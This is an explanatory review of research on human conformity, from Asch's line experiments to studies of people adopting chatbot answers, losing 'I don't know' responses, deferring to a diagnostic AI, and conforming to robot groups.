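# Whether AI systems can encourage independent judgement rather than conformity in their users

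## What conformity and independent judgement are, and how they are measured

Conformity is a change in a person's stated or private judgement towards the judgement of others, because those others hold it. Psychologists have studied it for most of a century, mainly in groups of people. Today the other party is often a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to generate language and used in today's chatbots. Sometimes it is several AI agents, which are LLM-based participants that act with some autonomy in a conversation or task. People adopt answers from these systems, sometimes in place of better answers of their own. Designers have also tried to encourage independent judgement with AI systems that disagree with the user, ask questions or withhold an answer until the user has given one. Whether these designs lead people to judge more independently is a separate question from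 whether people then judge better. Most of the concepts and measures that researchers use to study both questions are older than chatbots.

Suppose a bookkeeper correctly calculates that a loan of 2,000 euros at 5 per cent, compounded yearly under the contract, earns 205 euros in interest over two years. The bookkeeper then asks a chatbot, which gives 200, the figure for simple interest, and three more AI agents in the same workspace give the same answer. The bookkeeper may switch to 200, perhaps because AI systems are usually good at arithmetic or because it is awkward to disagree with all four. Or the bookkeeper may keep 205, either after rereading the contract and finding the clause on compounding or out of a habit of never believing chatbots. Rereading the contract is a much better way to reach 205 than habitual disbelief, because it is an exercise of independent judgement, which means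 weighing the evidence, including what others say, and accepting or rejecting their view on its merits.

### Asch's line experiments

Much of this research builds on experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran at American colleges in the early 1950s and described in full in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956). Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and judged which of three lines was the same length as a fourth, calling out their answers in the order of their seats. All but one were working with the experimenter. The remaining student, the "critical subject", sat next to last and so heard nearly everyone else first. On 6 of the 18 trials the group answered correctly, which Asch hoped would make it seem trustworthy. On the other 12, the critical trials, the group unanimously chose a line that was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. Its members did not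 argue with the subject or show surprise at his answers.

The task was easy, and 37 other students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's erred less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 critical subjects erred on 36.8 per cent of the critical trials. Individuals differed widely: 29 of the 123, or 24 per cent, never gave a wrong answer, 6 gave one on all twelve critical trials, and the rest were spread across the whole range in between. Subjects also behaved consistently over time. In a longer version with 36 critical trials and 19 subjects, the error rate was 37.6 per cent and hardly changed from the first third of the trials to the last.

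Nearly two thirds of the answers given under pressure were correct, so the results can be read as evidence of resilience as well as weakness. Textbooks have mostly emphasised weakness. In a survey of 20 textbooks by Griggs, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 14 gave the share of answers that followed the majority, and only one gave the larger share that did not. Sixteen mentioned that three quarters of the subjects yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95 per cent resisted at least once. Asch thought that the lines had influenced the answers more than the majority had, and he objected to theories that treated submission as the model for all social influence.

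*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports how subjects' error rates varied with the make-up of the group. A single opponent had little effect, and subjects erred on 3.6 per cent of trials. The rate rose to 13.6 per cent with two opponents and 31.8 per cent with three, but adding more, up to fifteen, made little further difference. Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority, since subjects erred only a quarter as often when one other person in the room answered correctly as they did against a unanimous majority.

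That person need not be right. When Asch had a dissenter choose a line even further from the truth than the majority's, subjects' errors dropped to 9 per cent. A dissenter who was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority reduced the majority's effect by about a third. A good part of the benefit therefore came from breaking the unanimity. The benefit did not always last. In one variant, a partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and subjects' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment. Researchers have since used robots and chatbots as the majority and artificial dissenters as the partner.

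Other papers give different figures for the same experiments. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), a study of conformity among AI models, gives a human baseline of 32 per cent that falls to 5.5 per cent with one correct ally, and attributes both figures to Asch's first publication, of 1951. In the 1955 report, 31.8 per cent is the figure for the variant with three opponents, and 36.8 per cent is the figure for the main series of 123 subjects, who faced larger groups. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) quotes 43 per cent, which matches the average for only one of Asch's three colleges, with 25 students. These discrepancies are small, but a study's AI result can look stronger or weaker depending on which figure it is compared with.

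Asch's finding has been replicated many times. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25 per cent. They also repeated the experiment at the University of Bern in 2021, with five confederates, six critical trials and 202 participants in the final analysis. Half of the participants received only a flat fee of 20 Swiss francs, while the other half could earn one franc more for each correct answer. The flat-fee group gave wrong answers on 33 per cent of critical trials, and the group paid for correct answers did so on 25 per cent. This suggests that people conform even when they have a small financial reason to answer correctly, but the experiment does not show what a larger reward would do.

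The same participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after hearing the confederates answer. When the confederates wanted more power for trade unions, 72 per cent of participants agreed, against 29 per cent when the confederates did not. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and note that it is close to the result for lines. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the political one compares a group under pressure to say yes with another under pressure to say no. No participants answered without pressure, so we cannot tell how far either group moved from what its members would otherwise have said.

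### Why people go along

Asch interviewed every subject after the session. Some who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some went along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results. Others took their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Other subjects came to believe that the majority was correct but kept reporting what they saw because they thought it was their duty.

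Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave two of these motives their current names. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about what is true. Normative influence is going along with others to meet their expectations, and so win acceptance or avoid disapproval. In the loan example, trust in the AI's arithmetic is informational and the discomfort of standing alone is normative. The two usually occur together, and Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them in an experiment where 101 students judged Asch's lines.

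Each student judged two series of lines, with 24 critical trials in all. Some sat face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. They saw lights that supposedly showed three other students' answers, but an assistant controlled the lights. The students who sat face to face with the confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction, and those behind partitions made 5.92. A third set of students also sat behind partitions, but the experimenters told them they were a team and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as the others behind partitions. Since every wrong answer counted against the team, students who trusted their own judgement of the lines had a reason to answer independently. Nearly half of the team members instead mentioned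 feeling obligated to the others.

Students behind partitions conformed less when they wrote down their own judgement before seeing the others' answers. Their average number of errors fell from 5.92 to about 1.4 when they wrote on paper, and to 3.90 when they wrote on an erasable pad that nobody else would see. Deutsch and Gerard took this to mean that people also feel bound by their own stated view, especially when somebody else might read it. This commitment protects a correct first answer, but it would presumably protect a wrong one too. Asch's task hardly tests that possibility, because almost everyone sees the lines correctly.

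This distinction helps explain why experiments on paying people for accuracy have had mixed results. Franzen and Mader review earlier experiments in which payment reduced conformity on easy tasks, increased it on hard ones, and increased it on trivia questions when participants could see the most popular answer. Payment should weaken conformity that comes from wanting to be liked, but it can strengthen conformity when people cannot answer a question themselves, because other people's answers may then be the best evidence they have.

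Deutsch and Gerard wrote that somebody who judges two lines and then learns that a reliable measuring instrument gives a different result may well change the judgement, but that one could hardly call this influence normative. In the 1990s, however, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers. For instance, people rate a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer prompts them for the rating than when another one does. This finding, which they called "computers are social actors", gives a reason to expect some normative influence from a chatbot too, even on users who know that it is a program.

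Another distinction is whether a person's private view changes. Compliance is public agreement without such a change. Conversion, a term the social psychologist Serge Moscovici made central to the study of minorities, is a change of private view, often delayed, that comes from thinking a position through. Moscovici argued that majorities mostly produce compliance, because people compare themselves with the group and want to fit in. A consistent minority, he argued, can make people think about the issue itself and convert some of them, though they may not admit it in public. A bookkeeper who writes 200 in the shared workspace but 205 in a private notebook has complied. If the bookkeeper comes to believe 200 is right, that is a private change, but it counts as conversion only if it came from thinking the matter through.

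The usual test compares public answers with private ones. Asch let 14 subjects write their answers while the majority still spoke aloud, and errors fell to 12.5 per cent of critical trials, about a third of the usual rate. That suggests most of the effect in the main series was compliance, but the estimate is rough because the group was small and all but one of the subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's. Sowden and colleagues used a more precise test. Each of 21 women judged the shade of a grey square on a scale from 1 to 99, alongside three confederates, sometimes aloud and sometimes by keyboard. Because each woman answered in both ways, the researchers could separate the influence that remained in private from the additional influence that appeared only in public. They found both, and the additional public influence grew when the majority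 rose from two to three.

### Independence and anticonformity

A person who does not conform may still be judging badly. In the 1960s the psychologist Richard Willis and others argued that there are two kinds of nonconformity, independence and anticonformity. An independent person gives the group's view the weight it deserves, which may be a lot. An anticonformist opposes a view because of who holds it. Anticonformists depend on the group as much as conformists do, because both need to know what the group thinks before taking a position.

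Researchers can easily mistake low conformity for independent judgement. Soffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Abrams and others in which people went along with an obviously wrong answer 32 per cent of the time when nobody mentioned group membership, 58 per cent when the answer came from members of their own group, and 8 per cent when it came from outsiders. People conformed less to outsiders because their relation to the source had changed, not because they were better at judging. Soffer and colleagues found a cruder version of this pattern in LLMs. Labelling the wrong majority "Group Green" and the model "Group Blue" cut the models' conformity from 13.3 to 4.2 per cent, although the colours meant nothing. They point out that the reduction did not come from any checking of the facts.

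Anticonformity can also distort the comparison of public with private answers. Sowden and colleagues cite a concern from Abrams and others that, in experiments like the one with Asch's 14 writers, a subject who writes while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and lean away from the group. This would make informational influence look smaller than it is. Sowden and colleagues therefore had their confederates type on some trials too.

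A better test varies whether the source is right. People who judge independently will follow the source more often when it is right than when it is wrong, to the extent that the available evidence lets them tell. Conformists will follow it in both cases, and anticonformists in neither. If the AI is always wrong, as the group was in Asch's critical trials, the experiment cannot distinguish independence from blanket distrust, because both produce a perfect score.

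### Two measures and a worked example

For questions with a right answer, researchers usually have the user answer, see the AI's answer, and answer again. They then measure how often users switch to the AI's answer in cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. Asch did not collect first answers from his subjects, so he had to compare them with a separate control group. Recording a first answer lets researchers see each change, though Deutsch and Gerard's results suggest that it may also make people less likely to change it.

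For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a user first estimates 100, the AI advises 160 and the user settles on 130, the weight is 30/60, or 0.5, because the user moved halfway towards the advice. A weight of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the user adopted it. A final estimate of 90 would give about −0.17, a move away from the advice that may be a sign of anticonformity. Researchers often cut the values off at 0 and 1, which makes such a move look the same as ignoring the advice. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded, even though the agreement may have made the user much more confident.

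The weight measures how far a person moved, but not whether the move was wise. If the true value is 150, the user who went from 100 to 130 reduced their error by 30, and full adoption would have been better still. If the true value is 100, the same step was a mistake. Over many estimates, the best weight depends on how accurate the user and the AI each are. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, with variances U for the user and A for the AI, a final estimate that gives the AI the weight w has the error variance (1 − w)²U + w²A, which is smallest at w = U/(U + A). For example, if the user's typical error is 20 and the AI's is 10, the variances are 400 and 100 and the best weight is 0.8. The typical error of the final estimate is then about 9, lower than either achieves alone. A user who moves four fifths of the way towards this AI's estimate is therefore making good use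 of the evidence, even though the move may look like deference.

The same holds for questions that are simply right or wrong. Let an AI answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and the user, alone, 60, and let their errors be independent. The questions then fall into four groups:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 48 | 12 |
| User wrong | 32 | 8 |

A user who always follows the AI scores 80, and one who never follows it scores 60. A user who picks the correct answer whenever either the AI's answer or their own is correct scores 48 + 32 + 12 = 92. If every question has only two possible answers, an anticonformist who always gives the answer the AI did not give scores 20.

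The rate of switching to wrong answers covers only the 12 questions in the upper right of the table. The user who never follows the AI has a perfect rate of zero but the second-worst score, because that user misses the 32 corrections in the lower left. A study that reports only how often people switch to wrong answers, and not how often they miss corrections, therefore cannot show that people judged better.

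The maximum score is 92, and few people will come near it. On the 44 questions where exactly one party is right, the user has to work out which. A user who chooses correctly on a share p of these scores 48 + 44p. Choosing by coin toss gives 70 on average, which is worse than the 80 from always following the AI. To beat 80, the user must choose correctly on more than 32 of the 44, or about 73 per cent. Below that level, users who often overrule the AI do worse than if they had always deferred to it, even if they think hard about every disagreement.

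This ceiling assumes that the user's and the AI's errors are independent. If all 20 of the AI's mistakes were on the 40 questions the user gets wrong, at least one of them would be right on only 80 questions, and a user who always chose correctly between the two answers would score no higher than one who always followed the AI. If the AI were wrong only where the user was right, the ceiling would be 100.

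## Why people adopt a single AI's answer

The simplest form of AI influence involves one person and one chatbot, with no majority to face and nobody else watching. Even so, people often give wrong answers that they would have avoided alone, and they feel surer of their answers than people who work unaided.

### From the question to the adopted answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. This differs from what psychologists call cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one task but stays in charge of the rest. A bookkeeper who reads a loan contract, sees that the interest compounds, and uses a calculator for the multiplication is offloading. If the bookkeeper instead asks a chatbot how much interest the loan earns and copies the reply, that is surrender,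 because the bookkeeper has also handed over the decision about which kind of interest applies.

Shaw and Nave start from the common distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Usually a hunch comes first, and a feeling of doubt or conflict then prompts slower thought. They treat AI as a System 3, outside the head, that can interrupt this sequence. A fluent reply is available within seconds, so people put less effort into working out the answer themselves. Its confident tone raises the user's own confidence and weakens the doubt that would have led to a check, so the user stops and takes the answer as their own. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw contrasts this with advice from a human expert, who knows only one field and is not always available. Human advisers also hedge and sometimes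 admit ignorance, which reminds the listener to weigh what they say.

Experiments have recorded whether people consult the AI, and then what they answer and how confident they are. The step in between, where their doubt fades, is still mostly inferred from those results.

### Experiments with a secretly unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in all, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind and the right one takes thought. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the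 chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of the problems correctly. The 238 with access to it scored 71.0 per cent where it was right and 31.5 per cent where it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (Shaw and Nave give the loss as 15 in their summary). Those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. So they had some ability to tell the two apart, but they rejected only about one wrong answer in five.

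The 80 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds. Its wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong, so some participants who followed the AI must have been going to make the same mistake anyway. Shaw and Nave did not collect answers from participants before they consulted the chatbot, which would have shown how many, but the loss in accuracy can be roughly estimated. The 14-point loss is an average over all the problems where the chatbot was wrong, including the 47 per cent on which participants never opened the chat. If they did about as well on those problems as people without a chatbot, they lost about 27 points on the problems where they did open it, falling from 46 per cent correct to about 19.

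Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, when participants had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2 per cent of the time, corrected it 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave count every adoption of a wrong answer as "surrender", although the experiments did not observe whether the participant had copied the answer without thinking or had worked through the problem and mistakenly agreed with the chatbot.

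The confidence ratings are better evidence that people were not checking much. Participants with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, where participants rated their confidence after every problem, their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

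Participants who trusted AI more were more easily misled. In the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. The same increase in the score on a two-minute reasoning test cut those odds by about three quarters. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, opened the chat less often, but they showed no clear sign of judging its answers more critically when they did open it.

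Some people resisted the chatbot's influence only by not consulting it. In the second experiment, 170 participants used the chatbot once or never. They trusted AI less than the 315 who used it more often, but they did no better on the reasoning test. Without time pressure, they scored 51.5 per cent. The more frequent users scored 80.0 per cent where the chatbot was right and 20.4 per cent where it was wrong, which averages to almost the same score. Like the user in the 100-question example who never follows the AI, those who rarely or never used the chatbot avoided its errors but also missed its corrections.

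### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, they got 32.6 per cent of problems right, against 46.9 per cent for people with unlimited time. The hurried participants opened the chat slightly less often, on 49.9 per cent of problems against 53.9, and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate, 72.3 per cent against 74.6. Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on the AI more. Pooling the three experiments gives weak evidence that hurried people surrendered more, partly because those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to have time to find the right one. When the chatbot was right, it helped hurried people most. Those who used it often scored 71.3 per cent, about twice as much as those who did not use it.

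In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. When the chatbot was wrong, they solved 45.5 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 30.7 per cent in the control group.

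This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but it looks less impressive when compared with how the same people did alone. Everyone in the third experiment also attempted one problem without the chatbot. The group with payment and feedback got it right 64.2 per cent of the time, and the control group 42.4 per cent. Compared with those baselines, a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 19 points in the group with payment and feedback and by 12 points in the control group. The baselines are imprecise because each person attempted only one problem alone. Still, payment and feedback seem to have made people think harder in general, which did not remove the harm from a wrong answer. Because the group received both together, the experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback had more effect.

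### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants were expected to answer every problem. Outside a test, a person who is unsure can often decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined whether AI makes people less likely to decline. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the space blank.

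The researchers asked about details that online text rarely mentions, because a language model trained on online text will tend to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment it also failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in later experiments the researchers showed participants wrong answers it had already produced. In the table, "no answer" is the percentage of questions on which participants withheld an answer, and "correct" is the percentage they got right.

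| Experiment | No answer, without AI | No answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36 | 6 | not reported | not reported |
| 1b, replication | 44 | 3 | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no money at stake | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2, money at stake | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3, no money at stake | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3, money at stake | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4, advice unasked, no money | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
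| 4, advice unasked, money | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, people without AI gave 28 correct answers per 100 questions, got 40 wrong and withheld 32. People with AI gave 11 correct answers, got 87 wrong and withheld 2. The fall from 28 to 11 means that people gave up answers they knew or would have guessed correctly, as well as using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

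The second experiment asked participants how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 for participants without AI and 75.9 for those with it. Participants with money at stake gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding, so answering paid on average only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In that condition, people with AI were correct on only 17 per cent of the questions but reported an average confidence of 73.5, so their decisions to answer were consistent with their mistaken confidence.

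Money made people somewhat more careful. In the second experiment, participants asked the AI for help on 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake and on 5.44 when it was not. In the third, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. Across the experiments, money raised the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 points. It also made them more willing to withhold an answer, except in the second experiment, but they remained far less willing than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on withholding but found no evidence that it did.

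In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically with each question, as AI summaries now do in many search engines. The results were nearly the same as when people had to ask for it. With money at stake, participants without AI lost less than a cent per question on average, while those shown the AI's answers lost about 6.5 cents. The effect therefore does not depend on people seeking out an AI's advice or feeling committed to it because they asked.

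Because the AI was almost always wrong, these results can distinguish deference from sensible delegation, which a study of a reliable assistant could not. People are no worse off if they stop saying "I don't know" because a good assistant gives them the answer. Here, saying "I don't know" was the better option, since people would have given fewer false answers and, when money was at stake, ended up with more money.

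The design shows that deferring to the AI led to bad results, but not that participants should have expected it to. Nobody told them that the model was bad at film details or, after each question, that its answer was wrong. Someone who has mostly had good answers from chatbots, and has never seen the film, has reason to think that the reply is probably right. For the participants without money at stake, a wrong guess was also no worse than a blank. The lost correct answers are harder to excuse, because people had some knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's reply.

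Experiments with a deliberately unreliable model also cannot show how often people come to harm when using a stronger one. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question, about a vehicle in an Italian comedy, but often answered the other five correctly. Copying answers from one of these models could have raised people's scores well above the 28 per cent they managed alone. The experiments also did not test whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. Shaw and Nave's results have a related limit, since hidden instructions produced the errors and their frequency does not show how often an ordinary assistant gets such puzzles wrong.

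### Chatbots and search engines on debated topics

Both sets of experiments used questions with one short answer. *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people about debatable statements, for example that social media is good for society or that bottled water should be banned. Each of the 194 participants was assigned one of four statements, listed arguments for and against it, and gave their own opinion. They then researched the topic with either a search engine or a chatbot built on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, and listed arguments and explained their opinion again.

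The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would learn fewer new arguments and reason less critically than search users, but found neither. Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58. On a four-point scale of critical reasoning, which scored how coherent the explanation was and how many perspectives it mentioned, chatbot users averaged 2.82 and search users 2.85. About two thirds of each group kept exactly the same opinion, and few people switched sides. Chatbot users also spent longer on the task, 479 seconds against 329, which seems inconsistent with the idea that a chatbot always reduces effort, though they may have had longer texts to read.

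The study was large enough to detect a moderate difference but could have missed a small one. Most participants lived in South Africa and had a university degree. Yu and colleagues cite much larger experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from LLM summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who used web search. The scale also measured how well people explained their opinion, not whether they checked what the chatbot told them.

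Even with these limits, the result suggests that a chatbot does not weaken reasoning on every kind of question. Participants wrote down their own arguments before they saw any others, and a similar step sharply reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. They also chose among familiar arguments on both sides, whereas someone who asks about a film or a puzzle can copy a single reply. The study did not vary either feature, so it does not show which of them mattered, if either did. Because the comparison group used search engines, the study also does not show how either tool affects reasoning compared with having no help.

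### When deferring is rational

A user who follows an AI that is usually right will do better than one who insists on working everything out, at least if the user cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be "adaptive or even optimal", and their data support this more strongly than their term "surrender" suggests. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 31.5 per cent when it was wrong and 71.0 per cent when it was right. If people treated a better or worse chatbot in the same way, their average score with a chatbot that was right on a share q of the problems would be 31.5 + 39.5q. This exceeds the unaided score of 45.8 when q is above 0.36. A chatbot that got most of the problems wrong could still have raised the group's average, because people did so badly unaided. Participants with payment and feedback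 in the third experiment did much better unaided, and for them the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.53.

The stakes are higher in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system works step by step, much as a doctor does, using a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revising its hypotheses as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them.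 On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47.

These figures leave a doctor little room to improve on the system by overruling it. Let a be the AI's accuracy and u the user's, and suppose that their errors are independent. Where exactly one of them is right, the user beats constant deference only by picking the right one more often than

a(1 − u) / [a(1 − u) + u(1 − a)].

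For complex cases, where a = 0.83 and u = 0.36, this is about 90 per cent, and for emergency cases it is about 82 per cent. Perfect choices would raise the score on complex cases only from 83 to 89 per cent. A doctor who overrules the system whenever its diagnosis seems odd would probably do harm, since a correct diagnosis of a rare disease may well seem odd.

In cases like these, the argument for deferring to the AI is strong, and trusting themselves first would be a bad ideal for doctors. Independent judgement includes weighing the evidence about who is likely to be right, so a doctor who knows these results and accepts the system's diagnosis of a complex case can still be judging independently. The participants in the film experiments had no comparable evidence about their AI. Much of the value of judgement therefore shifts from checking each answer to knowing which kinds of question an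 AI answers well. This can differ sharply between neighbouring subjects, and a model that solves difficult puzzles may still make up the colour of a cartoon turtle.

The medical results are also narrower than the scores may make them seem. The cases were simulated, the physicians worked individually and no specialist teams took part. EconoTimes notes that the study did not establish whether patients would receive better treatment or have better outcomes. A doctor who agrees with the system's diagnosis still has to discuss treatment with the patient, because the choice may depend on how the patient weighs a longer life against side effects.

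Somebody also has to test how well such a system works outside a simulation. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations of the same patients. This comparison works only if the physicians form their views without adopting the system's. If doctors everywhere deferred to the system, their agreement would no longer be evidence that it was right, and a decline in its accuracy would be harder to notice.

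People can also lose the ability to judge. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built from them. It attributes this to students giving up the reasoning itself, which they had still done when they used calculators and spreadsheets. Shaw and Nave cite a similar concern that doctors who get used to AI assistance with endoscopies may perform worse without it. Deferring to an AI can therefore be the best way to get an answer today but leave a person less able to recognise a bad answer later. This matters more if the person will need the skill, so a medical student has more reason to struggle with a case alone than a patient who wants a diagnosis.

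### Information, effort and social pressure

Most of the deference in these experiments looks like informational influence. Participants treated the AI's reply as evidence about the right answer, and the AI could not reward or reject them. Their higher confidence fits this reading, since they would have had no reason to feel surer if they were merely complying. They seem to have changed their private views, but when they did so with little thought, the change does not qualify as conversion.

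Informational influence does not fully explain this deference. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people consulted the AI less when they were paid for accuracy. If they had followed it only because they took it for the best evidence available, payment should have led them to consult it at least as often. Without payment, then, people probably deferred partly to save effort, which is neither informational nor normative influence. This also helps explain why they took so much advice from a chatbot when, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, people usually take too little from each other. In the studies they cite, people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate (a weight of advice of roughly 0.33). Those people had typically formed their own estimate before they saw the advice, whereas chatbot users can skip that work.

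Humanlike behaviour can add to the informational effect without any social pressure. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people defer more readily to an AI that seems to think as a person does, because it then appears capable of judging and reasoning. This is still trust in its competence, whereas social pressure would mean that a user agrees with a chatbot to please it or to avoid an awkward disagreement. That is possible, given the finding that people are polite to computers, but Shaw and Nave's participants typed their final answers into a survey and did not need to tell the chatbot that they had rejected its advice. Any pressure they felt may have come from the experimenters, who had put an AI tool next to every question and might have seemed to want people to use it. A direct test would vary whether the chatbot can see and react to the user's final answer,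 which neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues did.

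## How groups of AI agents create majority pressure

Unlike a single chatbot, several AI agents that give the same answer outnumber a user who disagrees, as the confederates outnumbered Asch's subjects. Developers have built groups of agents for health coaching and online discussion, and automated accounts on social media can also seem to form a majority. Researchers began testing artificial majorities before today's chatbots existed, by replacing Asch's confederates with robots.

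### Robots in Asch's experiment

Early attempts to create majority pressure with robots failed. *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) found that people conformed to a group of humans but not to a group of robots. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) reports figures from the same team's work in New Zealand. There, 23 students sat with four human confederates, 19 sat with four Nao robots, which are humanoid and about 58 cm tall, and others did the tasks alone. Participants judged lines and also gave the past tense of English verbs after hearing the confederates add "-ed" to other verbs, sometimes wrongly, as in "runned".

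For verbs with only one accepted past tense, students working alone used an "-ed" form 6 per cent of the time, those with robots 11 per cent and those with humans 27 per cent. For verbs with two accepted forms, such as "dived" and "dove", the figures were 39, 43 and 59 per cent. The differences between students with robots and those working alone were small enough to be due to chance. On easy lines, students made errors 2 per cent of the time alone and 1 per cent with robots.

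Using more robots and harder lines did not change this. Shiomi and Hagita (2016), in *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?*, asked 20 people to compare lines that differed by only 1 to 3 mm, while six small robots answered either in turn or in unison. Participants felt more pressure when the robots spoke in unison, but they did not follow the robots' wrong answers significantly more often. Several described the synchronised robots as cute.

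In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues found that a group of robots influenced children's judgements but had no measurable effect on adults. Twenty adults did Asch's line-judgement task alone, 20 with three human confederates and 20 with three Nao robots. Those with the human group were less accurate, and 83 per cent of their errors matched the confederates' answer. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots did worse on the trials where the robots were wrong, and 74 per cent of their errors matched the robots' answer. Random errors would have matched about half the time, because each question had two wrong lines.

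The children did no worse when the robots were right, which suggests that the children were not simply distracted. They may still have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as fellow participants. The study did not test children alongside child confederates, because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly. It therefore cannot show whether robots influence children more or less than other children do.

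In the same year, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, did find conformity in adults. Their 30 participants played a game with three small, snowman-shaped robots. In each round, the players chose which of six pictures best fitted a word, such as "irony". Half of the participants then saw how many players had chosen each picture before giving a final answer. The other half could also change their answer, but without seeing the robots' choices. In 6 of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose the same plausible picture, which differed from the participant's. Participants who could see this switched to the robots' picture 29 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could not.

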